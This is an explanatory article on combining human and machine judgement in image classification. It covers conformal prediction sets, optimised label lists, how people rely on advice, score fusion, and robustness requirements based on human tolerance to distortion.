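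### Prediction sets

A machine can also narrow down the options and leave the final choice to a person. A prediction set is a short list of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual way to build it is conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off from images with known labels:

1. For each of, say, 99 labelled images, subtract the probability the machine gave to the correct label from 1. A high score means the machine did badly on that image.
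2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, list every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the machine assigns a new image 48% for "cat", 31% for "dog" and 12% for "bear", the person chooses from a list containing only "cat" and "dog". With m labelled images and a target of 1 − α, the list contains the correct label with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), which is between 90% and 91% here. This probability is an average over all images, so it can be much lower for a particular category or noise level.

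In most of this research, the person has to choose a label from the list. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, cite a large experiment with real people that compared this rule with letting them choose any label. People were less accurate when they could choose any label. They gained fewer correct answers by going outside lists that lacked the right label than they lost by going outside lists that contained it or picking the wrong label from them.

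People confined to the list cannot choose the right label when the list omits it. If every list contained only VGG-19's first choice, it would include the right label for 88.9% of the ImageNet-16H photographs at the lowest noise level and 77.9% at the highest. People alone were right on 90.0% and 60.2%, so the one-label list would slightly lower their accuracy at the lowest level and greatly raise it at the highest. Longer lists would include the right label more often but would also give people more chances to choose a wrong one.

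A shift in noise also breaks the 90% guarantee, which requires new images to resemble those used to set the cut-off. Suppose the 15% cut-off was set using nearly clear photographs. On a very noisy picture, the network might spread its probability so evenly over sixteen labels that none reaches 15%, and the list would be empty. Resetting the cut-off with noisy images would lower it and produce longer lists, but the system would have to detect that the noise had changed.

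### The best list may leave out the likeliest label

De Toni and colleagues also show that conformal prediction doesn't always give people the most helpful list of labels. In a version of their example with animals, the machine correctly estimates that an image has a 40% chance of showing a cat, 35% a dog and 25% a bear. A simulated person can't recognise cats, so when shown one they pick one of the three labels at random. They also mistake 40% of dogs and 40% of bears for cats, but never confuse a dog with a bear.

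| List | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cat | 40% |
| Cat, dog | 41% |
| Cat, dog, bear | 49% |
| Dog, bear | 60% |

Removing the most likely label, "cat", raises accuracy by 11 points, because the person can tell dogs and bears apart perfectly once "cat" is no longer an option. Conformal prediction would never produce this list, since it adds labels in order of probability, starting with the most likely. However, the list guarantees a wrong answer for every cat, so average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing lists when recognizing cats is especially important.

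Finding the best list for every image is computationally hard in general. With sixteen labels, a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists, but that number doubles with each extra label. De Toni and colleagues propose a faster method that builds each list by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the person's predicted accuracy. In their simulations, this method found nearly the best lists and outperformed conformal prediction.

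The people in these simulations are also simulated, though some are based on real answers. The method assumes that shortening a list leaves the relative popularity of the remaining labels unchanged. If people call 60% of dogs "dog" and 20% "cat", it predicts that they will call 60/(60 + 20) = 75% of dogs "dog" when those are the only two options. Real people may treat a short list as a hint, or grow suspicious when the label they expected is missing. The experiment on freedom of choice is better evidence about real behaviour, although it doesn't test the new lists.

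### When people see the machine's advice

With ordinary advice, people see the machine's suggestion and may accept or ignore it. How well they choose seems to vary a great deal with the task. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked people to classify noisy photographs with advice from a machine. Some saw the advice alongside the photograph, and others saw it after giving their own answer. Participants' reliance on the advice was close to optimal.

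The bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gave a much less encouraging result. People who saw ResNet-50's labels without explanations accepted 89.9% of the right ones but also 58.8% of the wrong ones. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can tell when noise is hiding an object, while someone who doesn't know the birds may not realise which details matter.

Explanations made people more sceptical of the bird labels. One classifier explained its labels by marking parts of the photograph that matched parts of training pictures. Its users rejected 53.5% of wrong labels, compared with 41.2% without explanations, but they also accepted fewer of the right ones (86.0%). Half the labels in the experiment were wrong, so the added scepticism raised overall accuracy from 65.5% to 69.7%.

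With a more realistic mixture of right and wrong labels, the advantage would disappear. If the machine were right on 85% of birds and people behaved the same way, they would judge 82.6% of labels correctly without explanations and 81.1% with them, while accepting every label would be right 85% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because people might be less suspicious if they knew that most labels were right, but an experiment with many wrong labels can exaggerate the value of scepticism.

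People can also ignore good advice for reasons unrelated to the picture. In a 2025 experiment with noisy photographs, Almog found that worry about how others would see them led participants to disregard the machine's recommendations and perform worse. In one group, VGG-19 was 38 points more accurate than people's first answers. Ignoring a random tenth of its recommendations would therefore lower that group's accuracy by nearly four points compared with following all of them. An employer who wants staff to use good advice should be careful about treating independence from the machine as a sign of skill.

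Even someone who takes advice seriously can weigh it wrongly by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a person thinks a blurred animal has a 70% chance of being a dog and a 30% chance of being a cat. The machine has used everything the person noticed, plus a detail they missed, and correctly gives "cat" 60%. The person should now favour "cat". But if they treat the two opinions as independent, they will multiply the odds of "dog" and get 70/30 × 40/60 = 1.56, which is a 61% chance. They would then stick with "dog" and overrule the better-informed machine.

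### Choosing who to pair with the machine

Even when a formula always uses both opinions, the combined result can be worse than a good machine's alone. In a 2025 study of face recognition, about a quarter of the human-machine pairs performed worse than the machine alone when the pairs were not selected by skill.

The hidden-score model of Steyvers and colleagues shows how this could happen. An ideal pair gives more weight to its better member, but suppose a system simply averages the two sets of scores. The pair is then worse than the machine alone if the person's discriminability, relative to the machine's, is below:

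√(2 × (1 + ρ)) − 1

Here ρ is the correlation between their scores. Steyvers and colleagues used a correlation of 0.33 for people and networks, which gives a limit of 0.63. A person with half the machine's ability to separate right labels from wrong ones would therefore lower its accuracy, while a person with 80% of that ability would raise it. The correlation comes from noisy photographs of objects, so the exact limit may not apply to faces.

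Selective fusion avoids this loss by combining answers only when the person is skilled enough to help. This requires testing each person on images with known answers, and a short test can easily misjudge whether someone is skilled enough. The skill needed also depends on the distortion, so the same person might improve the machine's answers on rebuilt or striped images but make them worse on images where the machine is much more accurate.

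### Requiring machines to work where people can see

All of these arrangements need a person available in time, but a car can't wait for someone to label a pedestrian. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose a requirement for such systems: if a change to an image doesn't affect people's performance, it shouldn't affect the machine's either.

The researchers measured the change as 1 minus a score that estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives, so the measure runs from 0, for no visible loss, towards 1. About 2,000 people saw clear and distorted photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each contained a car. The researchers then estimated how much change people could tolerate before their accuracy dropped significantly.

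| Distortion | Change that people tolerated |
|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 |

A machine meets the first version of the requirement if it is at least as accurate within this range as on the original images. A second version requires it to give the same answers as on the original images, right or wrong, so engineers can check it without labelled images. People's tolerance can differ between the two versions. For changes in image contrast, it was 0.77 for accuracy but only 0.28 for giving the same answers.

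None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, and some fell well short. On the small CIFAR-10 images, one network's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed by an amount that people could tolerate.

Other failures mean much less. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 failed the test although its accuracy fell by only 0.45 points, from 99.5%. The test requires the drop plus 1.645 times its standard deviation to be zero or less. The standard deviation was 0.61 points, so the network would have needed to score about a full point higher on noisy images than on clear ones, which would have put it above 100%. Allowing a small margin, as an equivalence test does, would distinguish a trivial loss from a dangerous one.

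The human limits also support a narrower claim than the slogan suggests. Deciding whether a picture contains a car is much easier than choosing among sixteen categories, and the limits apply only to photographs similar to those tested. For frost, people tolerated a change of 0.84 on ImageNet pictures but only 0.61 on CIFAR-10 pictures. Drivers also see the road for longer than the 200 milliseconds allowed in the tests, so the limits may be too lenient for a self-driving car.

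The requirement compares a machine with its own performance on clear images, so a consistently bad machine can pass. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network meets it with an accuracy of 33% both before and after the change. Engineers would also need to set a minimum accuracy on clear images. The range ends where human performance begins to drop, so the requirement doesn't cover thicker frost or heavier noise. A driver in those conditions would still be on the road and see some of the cars.
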